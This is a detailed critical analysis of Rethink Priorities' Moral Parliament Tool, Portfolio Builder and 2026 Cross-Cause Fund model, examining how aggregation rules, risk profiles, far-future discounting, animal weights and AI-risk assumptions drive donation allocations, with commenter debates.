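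Dividing the scale by ten removes almost all the money for pandemics under every rule, and most of that money goes to hens. Multiplying the scale by ten gives pandemics nearly all the money under My Favorite Theory and expected choiceworthiness. In the Moral Marketplace, tuberculosis still gets 30%, because the pandemic project has no value at any scale in the worldview where only living people matter. Pandemics therefore can't get more than 70% under that rule.

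On these numbers, no deal would make all three worldviews better off, so Nash bargaining gives the same result as the Moral Marketplace. Approval voting would need a tie-breaking rule, because no allocation gets the approval of all three worldviews and many tie at 70%. The tied allocations give pandemics anywhere from almost nothing to about 55% of the budget. When the scale is ten times as large, every allocation with 70% approval gives pandemics at least half the budget.

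Expected choiceworthiness also needs all the worldviews to use the same units. If the living-people worldview scored tuberculosis at 1,000 rather than 100, the rule would give tuberculosis 92% of the money at the original scale instead of 25%, though that worldview would still rank the projects the same way. The Moral Marketplace result wouldn't change. Philosophers doubt that such scores are comparable across very different theories, such as a theory of justice and a theory of welfare. Rethink Priorities says in a footnote that Nash bargaining has this problem too. But multiplying one worldview's gains by ten multiplies every product of gains by ten, so the best deal stays the same.

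### What Rethink Priorities found

Rethink Priorities ran a similar test on the Cassandra Fund, using a parliament with the same number of delegates for each worldview. At the default scale, no worldview ranks the fund first, total utilitarianism ranks it sixth, and it gets little money under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining or approval voting. At ten times that scale, many more worldviews favour it strongly, as do expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still doesn't.

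Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to represent effective altruists, using a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds called themselves utilitarians. The delegates divided money among three global health projects, three for animals and three for catastrophic risks, including the AI project. My Favorite Theory strongly favoured catastrophic risks, expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp and AI, and ranked choice voting favoured shrimp. Approval voting spread the money widely but gave surprisingly little to standard global health work. The Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it most. Rethink Priorities says the same general patterns appear without diminishing returns.

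The same people, with the same values, can therefore support quite different budgets, and the parliament provides no way to choose which rule to use. Among views that are popular in effective altruism, Rethink Priorities thinks the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as the moral ones. If its scale is set high enough, even Artists without Borders ranks first for every worldview except one that counts only suffering. But the parliament was a rough reconstruction, because the survey didn't ask how uncertain individuals were, and the developers had to decide how many delegates each variety of utilitarianism should get.

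They also found it hard to agree on the numbers for worldviews and projects, even after many hours of discussion. Deontology is especially hard to put into numbers, because deontologists may care about which acts are permissible and have no use for a score.

### Spreadsheets, comments and replies

In the original tool, users can change the numbers on the website, but the changes disappear when they leave. A later version lets them save a parliament as a spreadsheet, then add, rename or delete projects, worldviews and the dimensions that connect them. They can't change the aggregation methods. Rethink Priorities has used the later version to build parliaments for healthcare budgets, GiveWell's charities, farmed animals and, more speculatively, growing the effective altruism movement.

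A user could also make AI risk explicit in the spreadsheet, though its makers don't suggest this, by adding a dimension with two categories, one for benefits that depend on AI being dangerous and one for benefits that don't. If the AI project's scale assumes a 10% risk, a worldview with that estimate would weight the first category at 1, and one with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would weight it at 0.038. Both would weight the second category at 1.

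Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues redefine scale in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* as a project's expected value, which already includes the chance of failure. They also leave out attitudes to risk because few of their health projects are very risky. They acknowledge that these attitudes matter more when projects have very different chances of failure or harm, as AI safety and bed nets do. Someone who enters an expected value as the scale of an AI project and then gives the project a 10% chance of success in the Risk tab counts the chance of failure twice.

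One commenter on the launch post was confused when expected choiceworthiness didn't put everything into the best option, then noticed that diminishing returns were on by default. They asked whether applying such a curve when comparing moral theories had any philosophical support, and suspected that many results depended on choices like this. The supplement justifies the square root on the practical grounds that early funding usually achieves more than later funding and that the function is easy to compute. That is a reasonable argument for some kind of curve, but it doesn't show that a square root is right for both AI research and cash transfers.

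Vasco Grilo, one of the cross-cause model's critics, wrote that he should give to whatever he thinks is most cost-effective, since he strongly endorses hedonistic utilitarianism and expected choiceworthiness. The team agreed that the tool wouldn't change the donations of someone completely certain of those views, but doubted that such certainty is justified and thought the tool could still help him coordinate with others. The team also agreed with another commenter, who argued that a parliament would be useful even to people who know all the relevant considerations, because they may still find no obvious answer.

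Prospective users told Rethink Priorities that the tool was too complex to use with the donors they advise, and Rethink Priorities requested funding for up to a month of staff time to add a short quiz and a simpler interface.

### The Portfolio Builder

The Portfolio Builder has only three options: global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk. For each, users choose a curve for how the value achieved grows with spending, either one of three presets or their own. The tool uses an isoelastic function, which in its usual form is:

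**value = k × x^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η)**

Here *x* is the money spent, *k* sets how much good the first dollars do, and *η* sets how fast returns diminish. If *η* is 0, every dollar does the same amount of good. If it is 0.5, a hundred times as much money does ten times as much good. If it is negative, returns increase.

Assumptions about how quickly returns diminish can reverse a ranking. In one of the developers' examples, animal welfare is extremely cost-effective at first. A donor who maximises expected value should give it almost nothing if its returns then fall quickly, but the whole budget if they fall slowly. The developers think debates about moral weights and the far future often neglect diminishing returns. Their examples use intuitive values that they haven't rigorously checked.

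The Portfolio Builder also lacks an input for AI risk. For each level of spending, it draws the outcome from three bell curves, one for success, one centred on zero and one for backfire. Users set the probability of each and the payoff from success. To choose a payoff for existential risk, the developers start from basis points, as Duffy did. If $1 billion spent successfully removes 3 basis points of risk and the next 120 years contain a trillion DALYs, success is worth 300 DALYs per $1,000. The 3 basis points could be 0.6% of a 5% risk or 7.9% of the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the tool treats both cases the same.

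If existential risk work is certain to avert 300 DALYs per $1,000, the tool tends to give it the whole budget when maximizing expected value. With a 10% chance of success, an 89% chance of no effect and a 1% chance of an equally large backfire, its expected value falls to 27 DALYs per $1,000. Global health and animal welfare then get some of the money under fairly conservative assumptions about those two areas. If global health work is almost certain to succeed, it dominates the portfolio.

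Users can also choose a rule for handling risk, or spread their credence over several. Most of the rules are ones Duffy used. A new one, tails-excluded expected value, ignores the most extreme outcomes, such as the best and worst 0.5%, and averages the rest. Risk-averse donors have a further reason to diversify, because two independent charities that each have a 50% chance of failing have only a 25% chance of both failing. But the tool assumes outcomes in the three areas are independent, which may not hold if a user enters three charities from the same field.

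Rethink Priorities reports that maximizing expected value often puts most or all of the budget into existential risk, and that even slight risk aversion moves large amounts to global health and animal welfare. In its example, existential risk projects have a low chance of success and a high payoff. They receive the whole budget under expected value but none under difference-making risk aversion with a power of 1.54, which corresponds to the moderate level of risk aversion in Duffy's reports. If the payoff is 10 or 100 times as large, some of the risk-averse rules, including one that ignores the most extreme 0.2% of outcomes, switch to putting everything into existential risk.

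Under these risk-averse rules, the result also depends on whether the user includes the probability of catastrophe in the payoff or in the chance of success. With the developers' numbers, a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of backfire, the power of 1.54 leaves the project worth about 4 DALYs per $1,000. The payoff of 300 DALYs is already averaged over whether a catastrophe would have happened, so the donor is averse only to the risk that the project doesn't work. If the user instead defines success as averting the catastrophe, $1 billion buys a chance of about 1 in 33,000 of saving a trillion DALYs, and a tenth of that chance of losing them. The expected value is still 27 DALYs per $1,000, but the risk-averse value is about −4.5. Excluding the tails would remove the project's effects altogether. Duffy modelled both ways of giving a donor credit, but the tool has no input for which one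 the user means.

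## The Cross-Cause Fund: how its model scores and allocates

On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which collects donations and divides them among other charitable funds according to a new model. The model builds on the Moral Weight Project, the CURVE reports on risk and two tools from 2024, the Moral Parliament Tool and the Portfolio Builder, which only give advice. At the same time Rethink Priorities launched the Donor Compass, a quiz that runs a donor's own beliefs through a version of the same model and gives them a personal split for their donations.

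### Eight funds and one split

The model first covered eight funds. Rethink Priorities has a financial history with the managers of most of them, which it discloses.

| Fund | What it pays for | Manager's ties to Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell All Grants Fund | Health and development programmes with strong evidence | Commissioned research |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | Reducing lead exposure worldwide | Part of Coefficient Giving, which gave grants and commissioned research |
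| EA Animal Welfare Fund | Farmed and wild animals | Gave grants; one Rethink Priorities employee advises it |
| Navigation Fund, General Farm Animal | Farmed animals | Gave grants |
| Navigation Fund, Cage-Free | Making sure companies carry out cage-free policies | Gave grants |
| Longview Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Nuclear safety | Gave grants |
| Longview Frontier AI Fund | AI safety | Gave grants |
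| Sentinel Bio | Biosecurity | None disclosed |

The team picked funds that it trusted to make good grants and that had enough data for a cost-effectiveness estimate. It hasn't yet added climate change, the protection of democracy or groups that try to improve giving itself. Rethink Priorities warns against judging a fund's quality by its absence.

The split recommended at launch dated from 18 May 2026 and assumed a $200 million budget. Chris Leong, a commenter on the launch post, put animal welfare's share at 46%, and Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, answered him without disputing it. Another commenter put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share at 13% ($26 million), which leaves 33% ($66 million) for the two Navigation funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the team is less confident in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds because that split depends on how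 much of the total extinction risk comes from each danger.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that animals receive a large share of the money because most beings that can plausibly suffer are animals, some campaigns help very many of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a fall in extinction risk. Animals don't receive all of it because some worldviews value future people highly, the team takes seriously the possibility that animals matter far less than humans, and animal funds run out of very good projects sooner than global health funds do.

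Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass quiz asks four main questions, each with preset answers that users can fine-tune. An advanced mode shows every input and lets users choose how to combine worldviews. *Donor Compass* recommends the default split for most donors, and the quiz for people who want to see what their own values imply. Anyone giving the fund more than $500,000 can submit a preferred split from the quiz.

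Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round paid out more than $700,000 according to the recommended split, but the model assumes a budget almost 300 times as large. The best split depends on the amount because, as money flows in, each fund's best projects become fully funded and other funds become better value. Rethink Priorities defends the large budget by treating each gift as part of the giving of a "megadonor", whose total determines the split. This makes sense if other donors are filling the same funds at the same time. Otherwise, by the model's own numbers, a $700,000 round does somewhat less good than it would with a split worked out for that amount.

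The fund aims to pass donations on within eight weeks when a recipient has good projects ready. It holds some money back because the recommended amount for some funds is several times their current budget.

### From a fund's effects to a score

For each fund, the team estimates how much good the next dollar does and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more money. It simulates the fund's effects thousands to millions of times. It measures global health funds in years of life saved, years of disability averted and one-year doublings of a person's income. It measures animal funds in years of suffering averted, separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates, and catastrophic-risk funds in expected years of human life saved.

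The estimate for cage-free campaigns depends heavily on judgement. Duffy, who explained it in the comments on Rethink Priorities' report of the first round, started from two estimates for The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for farmed animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities roughly as GiveWell assesses health charities, estimated that it helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar. The charity's own report gave 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024, without counting how much sooner its campaigns made companies change. Duffy multiplied that number by 6 to 15 to account for the earlier changes, then cut the result by 70%, because a dollar spent in 2026 probably does much less than the average past dollar. She gave the two estimates equal weight and got about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

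Vasco Grilo, who also examined the 2023 cross-cause model, objected that Duffy discounted only the charity's own figure, even though the evaluators' estimate also describes average spending. Cutting both by 70% would give a combined figure of about 5 hens per dollar. Grilo thought the right cut for the evaluators' more recent estimate was smaller than 70%, so the answer probably lies between 5 and 10. Duffy agreed that the value of the next dollar is what matters, but said that estimates of past averages were the best the team could find. Grilo's question also led her to correct a typo in the published range, which had ended at 22.

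In the May version, the results for each fund filled a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. A worldview then turned the grid into one score, by adding up this quantity for every effect the fund has:

**score of an effect = moral weight × sum of (value in each period × discount factor for that period)**

Rethink Priorities published a worked example using data from 31 March 2026. Its first worldview counts only humans, takes expected value at face value and gives some weight to the far future. It sets a year of life at 1, a year of disability at 0.8 and an income doubling at 0.3. For GiveWell's main effect, the calculation looks like this:

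| Period | Discount factor | GiveWell's life-years | Counted life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 years | 1.00 | 11,706 | 11,706 |
| 5 to 10 years | 0.95 | 910 | 865 |
| 10 to 20 years | 0.85 | 325 | 276 |
| 20 to 100 years | 0.70 | 65 | 46 |
| 100 to 500 years | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 500 years | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about 12,890. Adding less disability and higher incomes brings GiveWell's score to 20,024.

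Rethink Priorities labels this effect "lives saved", but the numbers only make sense as life-years. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives effects per $1 million. If the example uses the same scale, GiveWell saves about 13,000 life-years per $1 million, or one life-year for $77. Saving a child with 60 years left to live would then cost about $4,600, which fits GiveWell's own figures.

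The timing in the table is odd. A child saved today will live most of those 60 years more than 20 years from now, yet 90% of the life-years fall in the first five years. The model seems to count the whole life at the moment of saving it. If it counted each year when the child lives it, the discount factors above would cut this effect by about a fifth, and a worldview that counted only the next 20 years would leave out two-thirds of the child's remaining life. The catastrophic-risk funds don't get this advantage, since Duffy says the model counts the value of civilisation in the year when it occurs.

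The biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio, scores 1.12 × 10^31 under the same worldview. Almost all of that comes from effects after 500 years, which are around 10^32 life-years before the discount. A project could reach that size by removing one basis point of extinction risk per $1 billion from a future of 10^39 life-years. Duffy says the model largely assumes a time of perils, so a project that lowers the risk for a short time also raises the chance of reaching a long, safe future. She calls this assumption a weakness because the risk might stay constant or rise and fall several times. The team chose it partly to keep the mathematics manageable and partly because many people who work on these risks believe it.

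The two scores differ by a factor of about 6 × 10^26. The far future's discount factor would have to drop from 0.1 to about 2 × 10^-28 for the far future to count no more than GiveWell's whole score. In practice, a user would get the same ranking with any factor other than 0. Clara Torres Latorre, another commenter, suspected this from the formula alone, and Duffy confirmed that the results can be sensitive to any nonzero weight on the last period.

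### Distrusting the best outcomes

The score also depends on the risk profile. The neutral profile uses plain expected value. The others include one that multiplies all harm by five and several versions of the weighted linear utility theory from Duffy's reports. Another, which the team calls upside-skeptical, distrusts the most optimistic simulations. It counts a result in full up to the 97.5th percentile of the fund's distribution. Above that, the weight at percentile *p* is:

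**weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))**

The weight is 22% at the 98th percentile, 5% at the 98.5th, 1% at the 99th and zero from the 99.9th up. The model then divides by the average weight. The top 2.5% of outcomes keep about an eighth of their normal influence, so the effect is close to deleting the best 2.2% of outcomes.

Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 0.5% chance of doing 30 units of harm, and a 97.5% chance of having no effect. It is four times as likely to help as to harm, and the good would be more than three times as large as the harm.

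| Profile | Score of the example project |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.85 |
| Harm counts five times | 1.25 |
| Upside-skeptical | −0.08 |
| Upside-skeptical, and harm counts five times | −0.70 |

The upside-skeptical score is negative because the profile discounts the part of the distribution that contains all the good outcomes but gives the harm its full weight. If the profile also discounted the worst 2.5% of outcomes, the score would be about 0.07. If the chance of success were 3% instead of 2%, the original profile would give a score of about 0.7. Rethink Priorities calls the 2.5% cut a judgement call and acknowledges that a different threshold would have produced different results.

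The same thing happens to the real funds when the only change is from the neutral to the upside-skeptical profile.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside-skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity fund | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score falls by 1%, because its best simulated results are not much better than its typical ones. The biosecurity fund's score turns negative, so GiveWell gets all of a $10 million budget that would otherwise have gone to biosecurity. In the example project, by far the most likely outcome is no effect, and the score is negative only because the profile treats good and bad luck differently. A negative score therefore doesn't imply that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, although Rethink Priorities interprets the biosecurity fund's score that way.

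The negative score is 22 times smaller in magnitude than the positive one, but still far larger than GiveWell's. Counting the far future magnifies small chances of harm as much as small chances of success. Duffy pointed out that someone who is highly risk-averse and gives the last period a weight of only 1% might therefore avoid some catastrophic-risk funds, for fear of damaging the long-run future.

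### Fourteen worldviews and a budget

The default split comes from 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, discount factors and risk profile. Each also has a discount for the chance that AI makes other work moot, and a credence, with the credences adding up to 100%. Five worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, give no weight to anything that happens more than 100 years from now. Duffy calls these "clueless" because they suit a donor who thinks nobody can know whether such distant effects are good.

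According to a commenter named Benton, consequentialist views, which judge actions by their results, hold 60% of the credence in the model, far more than he would give them. He prefers W. D. Ross's theory, in which people have several basic duties that can conflict, but the model has no worldview for it. Duffy suggested approximating it in the advanced mode. Rethink Priorities concedes that its versions of non-consequentialist theories only imitate the theories' recommendations, because those theories don't score every option. The model also omits virtue ethics and the capabilities approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be.

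The model allocates money in steps of $2 million, so a $200 million budget takes 100 steps. After each step, it lowers the score of every fund that received money, using that fund's diminishing-returns curve. The curve gives a multiplier that starts at 1. When the multiplier is 0.5, a dollar achieves half as much as the first dollar did. Once it reaches zero, the fund gets no more money.

In the worked example, which allocates $100 million in steps of $10 million, the neutral worldview gives $60 million to the biosecurity fund, $40 million to another catastrophic-risk fund with almost the same score, and nothing to GiveWell. Diminishing returns can't change GiveWell's share until the other funds' multipliers are practically zero, because their scores start about 10^26 times higher than GiveWell's. For a worldview like this one, the diminishing-returns curves mostly determine how to divide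 the money among funds of the same kind.

The model also treats all diminishing returns alike, whether the remaining projects are less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. A risk-averse donor would care about the difference, and the team lists this as a limitation.

The worldviews have to agree on one budget, which is where the aggregation methods come in. The example gives 80% credence to the upside-skeptical worldview and 20% to the neutral one, and tries two methods on $10 million:

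- **Splitting by credence.** This works like the Moral Marketplace. GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets $2 million.
- **Maximizing expected choiceworthiness.** The biosecurity fund gets all $10 million.

The second result follows from the size of the scores. The biosecurity fund's average score, weighted by credence, is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29, or about 1.8 × 10^30, while GiveWell's is about 19,800. Rethink Priorities says the neutral worldview's huge scores overwhelm the skeptical worldview's, which it puts at around 10^4. But the skeptical worldview also gives biosecurity a huge negative score, though at 80% credence it isn't large enough to outweigh the neutral worldview's positive one. If the credence in the neutral worldview fell below about 4.4%, the average would turn negative and GiveWell would get the whole budget. A donor whose credence in risk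 neutrality fell from 5% to 4% would therefore move the whole budget under this method, but only 1% of it under the first method.

Splitting the budget by credence also gives steadier results at larger amounts. With $100 million and 30% credence in the skeptical worldview, GiveWell gets $30 million because it remains that worldview's best option at every step. Likewise, the five clueless worldviews in the default settings would determine how $60 million of a $200 million budget is spent, regardless of how large people think the far future is.

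Rethink Priorities gives each method a credence, uses each one to allocate the whole budget, and averages the allocations, weighted by credence. If expected choiceworthiness had a 10% credence in the example and splitting by credence had 90%, GiveWell would get 72% and biosecurity 28%. Averaging the allocations instead of the scores limits fanaticism, because a method that gives everything to the option with the highest score can direct only its own share of the money. The team advises against giving any single method more than half the credence, and says it favours bargaining methods such as Nash bargaining. It also commissioned a report on the subject from Harry Lloyd, a philosopher who specialises in moral uncertainty. The credences in the methods are still a matter of judgement, and Davis says he chose the methods.

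### What changed by November 2026

The team has revised the model since the launch. This table compares the May description with the one on the fund's website in November.

| Part of the model | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| Future effects | One discount factor per period | Separate factors for wash-out and cluelessness in each period |
| Distrust of the best outcomes | One of eight risk profiles | A separate input, next to the risk profile |
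| Animals | One moral weight per species | A probability of moral status, and a weight if the animal has it |
| Human life-years | One category | Years saved, and years lived by people born later |
| Unit of comparison | A year of human life | A year of human disability |
| Effects of AI on other causes | A discount on funds outside AI risk | A multiplier for each fund |

Wash-out is the possibility that a project's effects fade, or that the future is smaller than the model assumes. Cluelessness is the possibility that any guess about whether the distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary. In May, donors had to adjust the same discount factor whether they doubted that effects last, thought nobody could know whether distant effects are good or bad, or cared only about people alive today. Duffy had named this as a weakness in her replies to commenters. Each of these views now has its own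 input, and donors who care only about people alive today can set the value of years lived by people born later to zero.

With the change to how the model handles animals, hen campaigns can score lower under risk-averse worldviews because of the chance that hens don't matter. The May version treated a 50% chance that a hen matters, with a weight of 0.8 if she does, the same as a 100% chance of a weight of 0.4.

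Rethink Priorities says that it handles uncertainty about the far future by assigning probability distributions to all inputs, but in answer to a question about limitations, it says that most inputs are point estimates. The first statement may refer to the simulations of each fund and the second to the worldviews. At launch, the team promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which it was still working on in November. Until it is published, donors can only adjust the inputs one at a time and see how the results change.

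### Who built the model

Nick Laing, a commenter, thinks that effective altruists should give far more to animal welfare than they do, but he worried about bias towards animals and catastrophic risks. He asked Claude to rank the research team's interests based on their past work. By his account, half of the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, two had worked closely on the Moral Weight Project, and none had a special interest in global health. He argued that a project like this involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, so the team should start with a wide range of opinions.

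Davis replied that Laing was looking at the wrong people. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself had started a global health charity, managed the EA Animal Welfare Fund and supported AI projects. Rethink Priorities' global health researchers also commented on the assumptions. He added that people from all three fields had complained to him that the team favoured the other two. Mainly, he argued that counting backgrounds is a crude measure and that, because the inputs are public, critics should identify a specific one they think is wrong.

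Laing's mistake was understandable. He had looked for the cross-cause team on Rethink Priorities' website and found the page of its Worldview Investigations Team, and Rethink Priorities' *A team built for cross-cause thinking* describes the project's staff as drawn mostly from that team and one other. Laing also pointed out that economists as good as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman could do excellent work and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Davis liked the comparison but noted that people can see where Stiglitz and Friedman disagree because both published, and he wished another group would build a competing model.

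Davis's test works well for numbers, such as the weight given to a hen, but less well for decisions about what to leave out, because a missing effect has no entry for a critic to dispute. He also argued that it is hard to tilt the result deliberately, since the effect of changing most inputs is hard to predict. But he admitted that animal weights and the cost-effectiveness of each field are exceptions, and those are the inputs Laing was worried about.

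Laing had also asked for clearer statements of conflicts of interest. Rethink Priorities says that none of the fund managers had a say in which funds it chose, and that it estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently. But seven of the eight funds belong to organisations that have given Rethink Priorities grants or paid it for research. Most of these ties would bias the team in different directions, so they don't obviously favour one cause. They do give the team a reason to be lenient with all the recipients, and few people outside the Cross-Cause Fund have the data to check its estimates.

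Laing's last complaint was that the organisation answers criticism politely and cleverly without changing its mind. Davis apologised for how the team had come across and pointed to a reply in the same thread where he had admitted that one input was shaky. The November 2026 version is better evidence that the organisation does change its mind, since it includes at least one change that Duffy had discussed with commenters in May.

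### The lowest animal weight on offer

The first question in the Donor Compass is how much animals should matter, with four possible answers. The lowest is that only humans matter, which gives every animal a weight of zero. Grilo objected that this is unreasonable because it requires certainty that no animal feels anything. The next is that animals matter much less than humans, which values a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. Neither answer fits someone who scales welfare by neuron count, which gives a shrimp a thousandth of that value. Grilo named himself, Laing and the philosopher William MacAskill among the people whose best guesses fall between these two answers.

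The gap affects the ranking. In Duffy's few-generations model, a set of low welfare ranges for shrimp that started at 0.1% made a project to clean shrimp farms' water about as good as nets. With a welfare range of one millionth, the same project would be worth practically nothing. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can shift the animal share substantially, because there are so many of them.

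Grilo suggested letting users choose an exponent between 0 and 2 to apply to the ratio of neuron counts. An exponent of 0 gives every species the same weight as humans, and an exponent of 1 makes weight proportional to neurons. He found that an exponent of 0.188 roughly reproduces the welfare ranges in Fischer's book, which puts a shrimp at about 7% of a human. One adjustable exponent would therefore cover both his view and the Moral Weight Project's.

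Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable, but said that early testers had wanted a simpler quiz and that people with detailed opinions should use the advanced mode. The advanced mode works for Grilo, who knows what number he wants. A donor who feels that shrimp matter a tiny amount is unlikely to open it, and will probably end up with a weight of either zero or 0.1%. Adding a fifth answer would fix that and make the quiz only slightly more complicated.

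Grilo also asked for an "I don't know" option. Laing liked the idea, though he thought that asking users to spread credences over the answers would be too complicated for a public quiz. Grilo doesn't endorse any particular set of weights and thinks the priority should be research that narrows them down. The model couldn't recommend such research, because none of its eight funds pays for it specifically. Duffy said that the team hopes to add research and other indirect work later.

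### Effects on bystanders

The model counts only a fund's effects on the people or animals it is trying to help. Grilo's main example of an omitted effect is the one on soil insects. Hens in different housing eat different amounts of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live there. He estimates that, if insects have the weights in Fischer's book, cage-free campaigns change the welfare of those insects far more than they improve the welfare of hens, but he has little idea whether the change is good or bad. A donor who is averse to causing harm might then prefer doing nothing to funding a hen campaign, although Duffy had found such campaigns to be robust under nearly every kind of risk aversion she tested.

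Duffy answered that modelling is most useful when researchers know enough to decide which effects to include and can support the main numbers with some evidence. She said that neither condition holds for soil animals, and that the team has no method yet for treating indirect effects equally across all funds. She thought speculating about such effects would be irresponsible. Grilo replied that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also extremely uncertain. Laing agreed that the comparison was fair, but said he would leave both kinds of effect out of the model.

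Duffy then defended the distinction by arguing that researchers already have frameworks for valuing a lower risk of extinction, and that people in that field at least agree the end of civilisation would be bad. Duffy said there is no such agreement about whether more ants in the soil is good or bad. This is a reasonable ground for starting with extinction risk, but people who agree that extinction would be bad can still disagree about whether a particular project makes it more or less likely. The agreement also covers only the human side, since the model values survival in human life-years alone and leaves out the farmed animals that would exist alongside those humans. A commenter's 2023 objection to Duffy's few-generations model also applies to this one.

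Michael St Jules, another commenter, thought the importance of the soil depends on the kind of risk aversion. A donor who wants to avoid the worst states of the world has no special reason to reject hen campaigns, because they don't make those states more likely. A donor who compares every project with doing nothing, and counts harm more than benefit, would reject most projects for vertebrates, since any of them might harm a huge number of insects. He suggested discounting extreme harm as well as extreme benefit, so that effects on invertebrates wouldn't determine every result. The upside-skeptical profile discounts only extreme benefit.

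Davis wants the model to include indirect effects eventually, but without rewarding or punishing a field merely for having data on them, and without letting deeply uncertain indirect effects dominate every result. Grilo asked what the team would do if it turned out that nobody can tell whether most projects are better than nothing. He thought that would be worth knowing, and that a model shouldn't rule it out in advance. Rethink Priorities planned to add indirect effects later in 2026, but the November description of the model's inputs doesn't include them.

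## What the AI assumptions do to the Cross-Cause Fund's allocation

Chris Leong questioned the 46% share for animal welfare, asking whether the model allows for AI changing the world so much that today's charity work stops mattering. Beliefs about AI affect the model in three places: the estimate of what Longview's Frontier AI Fund achieves, a discount on every other fund, and the size of the future that an AI catastrophe would destroy.

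AI safety gets less of the money than some readers think. In August 2026, a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement objected that animals get 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that AI risk gets twice as much as public health, or about a third of the fund. If animals get 46%, the first ratio puts human welfare at about 18%, which leaves 36% for AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons together. The commenter seems to have counted all three as AI.

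### The AI fund's score

To score the AI fund, Rethink Priorities needs to know AI's share of total extinction risk and how much of that risk a grant removes. Its methodology page doesn't give either figure or name a published forecast as the source. Rethink Priorities says it consulted experts in its network and arrived at best guesses, and it lists both figures among the model's uncertain inputs.

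The scores based on those guesses are easier to find. These come from Rethink Priorities' walkthrough of the model, which uses data from 31 March 2026. They are calculated for a worldview that counts only humans and gives some weight to the far future, with no AI discount.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside-skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons (Longview) | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
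| AI (Longview) | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Under the neutral profile, the AI fund scores a tenth as high as the biosecurity fund. If the model values the future equally for both, the gap has to come from how much extinction risk each fund removes per dollar. Ord attributed about 60% of total existential risk to AI, which leaves at most 40% for pandemics. With those shares, a dollar to the biosecurity fund would have to remove at least 15 times as large a fraction of pandemic risk as a dollar to the AI fund removes of AI risk. If both removed the same fraction per dollar, the AI fund would score at least 1.5 times as high as the biosecurity fund.

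The AI fund's upside-skeptical score is more surprising. It is negative, and in magnitude it is about 50 times the biosecurity fund's negative score and 25 times the AI fund's own positive score. All three catastrophic-risk funds have negative scores under this profile because it discounts the best outcomes but counts all harm in full. The size of the AI fund's score also sets a lower limit on the harm in the simulations.

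The profile's last step divides by the average weight of 0.978. Undoing that step gives −2.65 × 10^31 for the remaining benefits minus the harm, so the expected harm must be at least 2.65 × 10^31. The neutral score, which is all the benefits minus the same harm, is only 1.10 × 10^30, so the expected benefits exceed the expected harm by at most about 4%. If the harm were 5% larger, the AI fund's score would be negative even for a donor with no risk aversion. By contrast, the biosecurity fund's benefits could be up to 23 times its harm.

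Rethink Priorities doesn't comment on this near-cancellation in the walkthrough. One explanation is that the team thinks AI grants are almost as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. If successes and backfires were the same size, a 4% margin would mean about 51 successes for every 49 backfires. That would be much more pessimistic than the default settings of the 2023 cross-cause model, where the AI megaproject's expected benefit was almost eight times its expected harm. Dickens and Yudkowsky would find this view reasonable, but it is an odd basis for recommending donations to AI safety.

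The other explanation is noise, which made the 2023 model's averages for extinction projects switch sign from run to run. If the March data included one sample in which a project backfired and the future was enormous, that sample would produce both the small neutral score and the huge negative one. Rerunning the simulation with different random numbers would show which explanation is right. Rethink Priorities' Data Viewer shows each fund's effects under every risk profile and lets readers compare two versions of the data side by side.

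The small margin also matters for the other cautious profiles, because multiplying harm by more than about 1.04 would make the AI fund's score negative. Multiplying harm by five would lower the score to −1.05 × 10^32 or below.

### What a larger AI share would change

Under the neutral profile, someone more worried about AI should give more to the AI fund, but the effect is weaker than it might seem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives AI 60% of the extinction risk, biosecurity 30% and nuclear war 10%. If each fund's score is proportional to its share, AI would need about 94% of the total risk before the AI fund overtook both of the others.

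The same example shows why Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the shares can move a lot of money. The biosecurity and nuclear scores differ by less than 1%. Raising the nuclear share from 10% to 10.1% of the total would put the nuclear fund ahead, and the first $10 million would go there instead of to biosecurity. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. This matters less with a larger budget, because the two funds share the money as their returns diminish.

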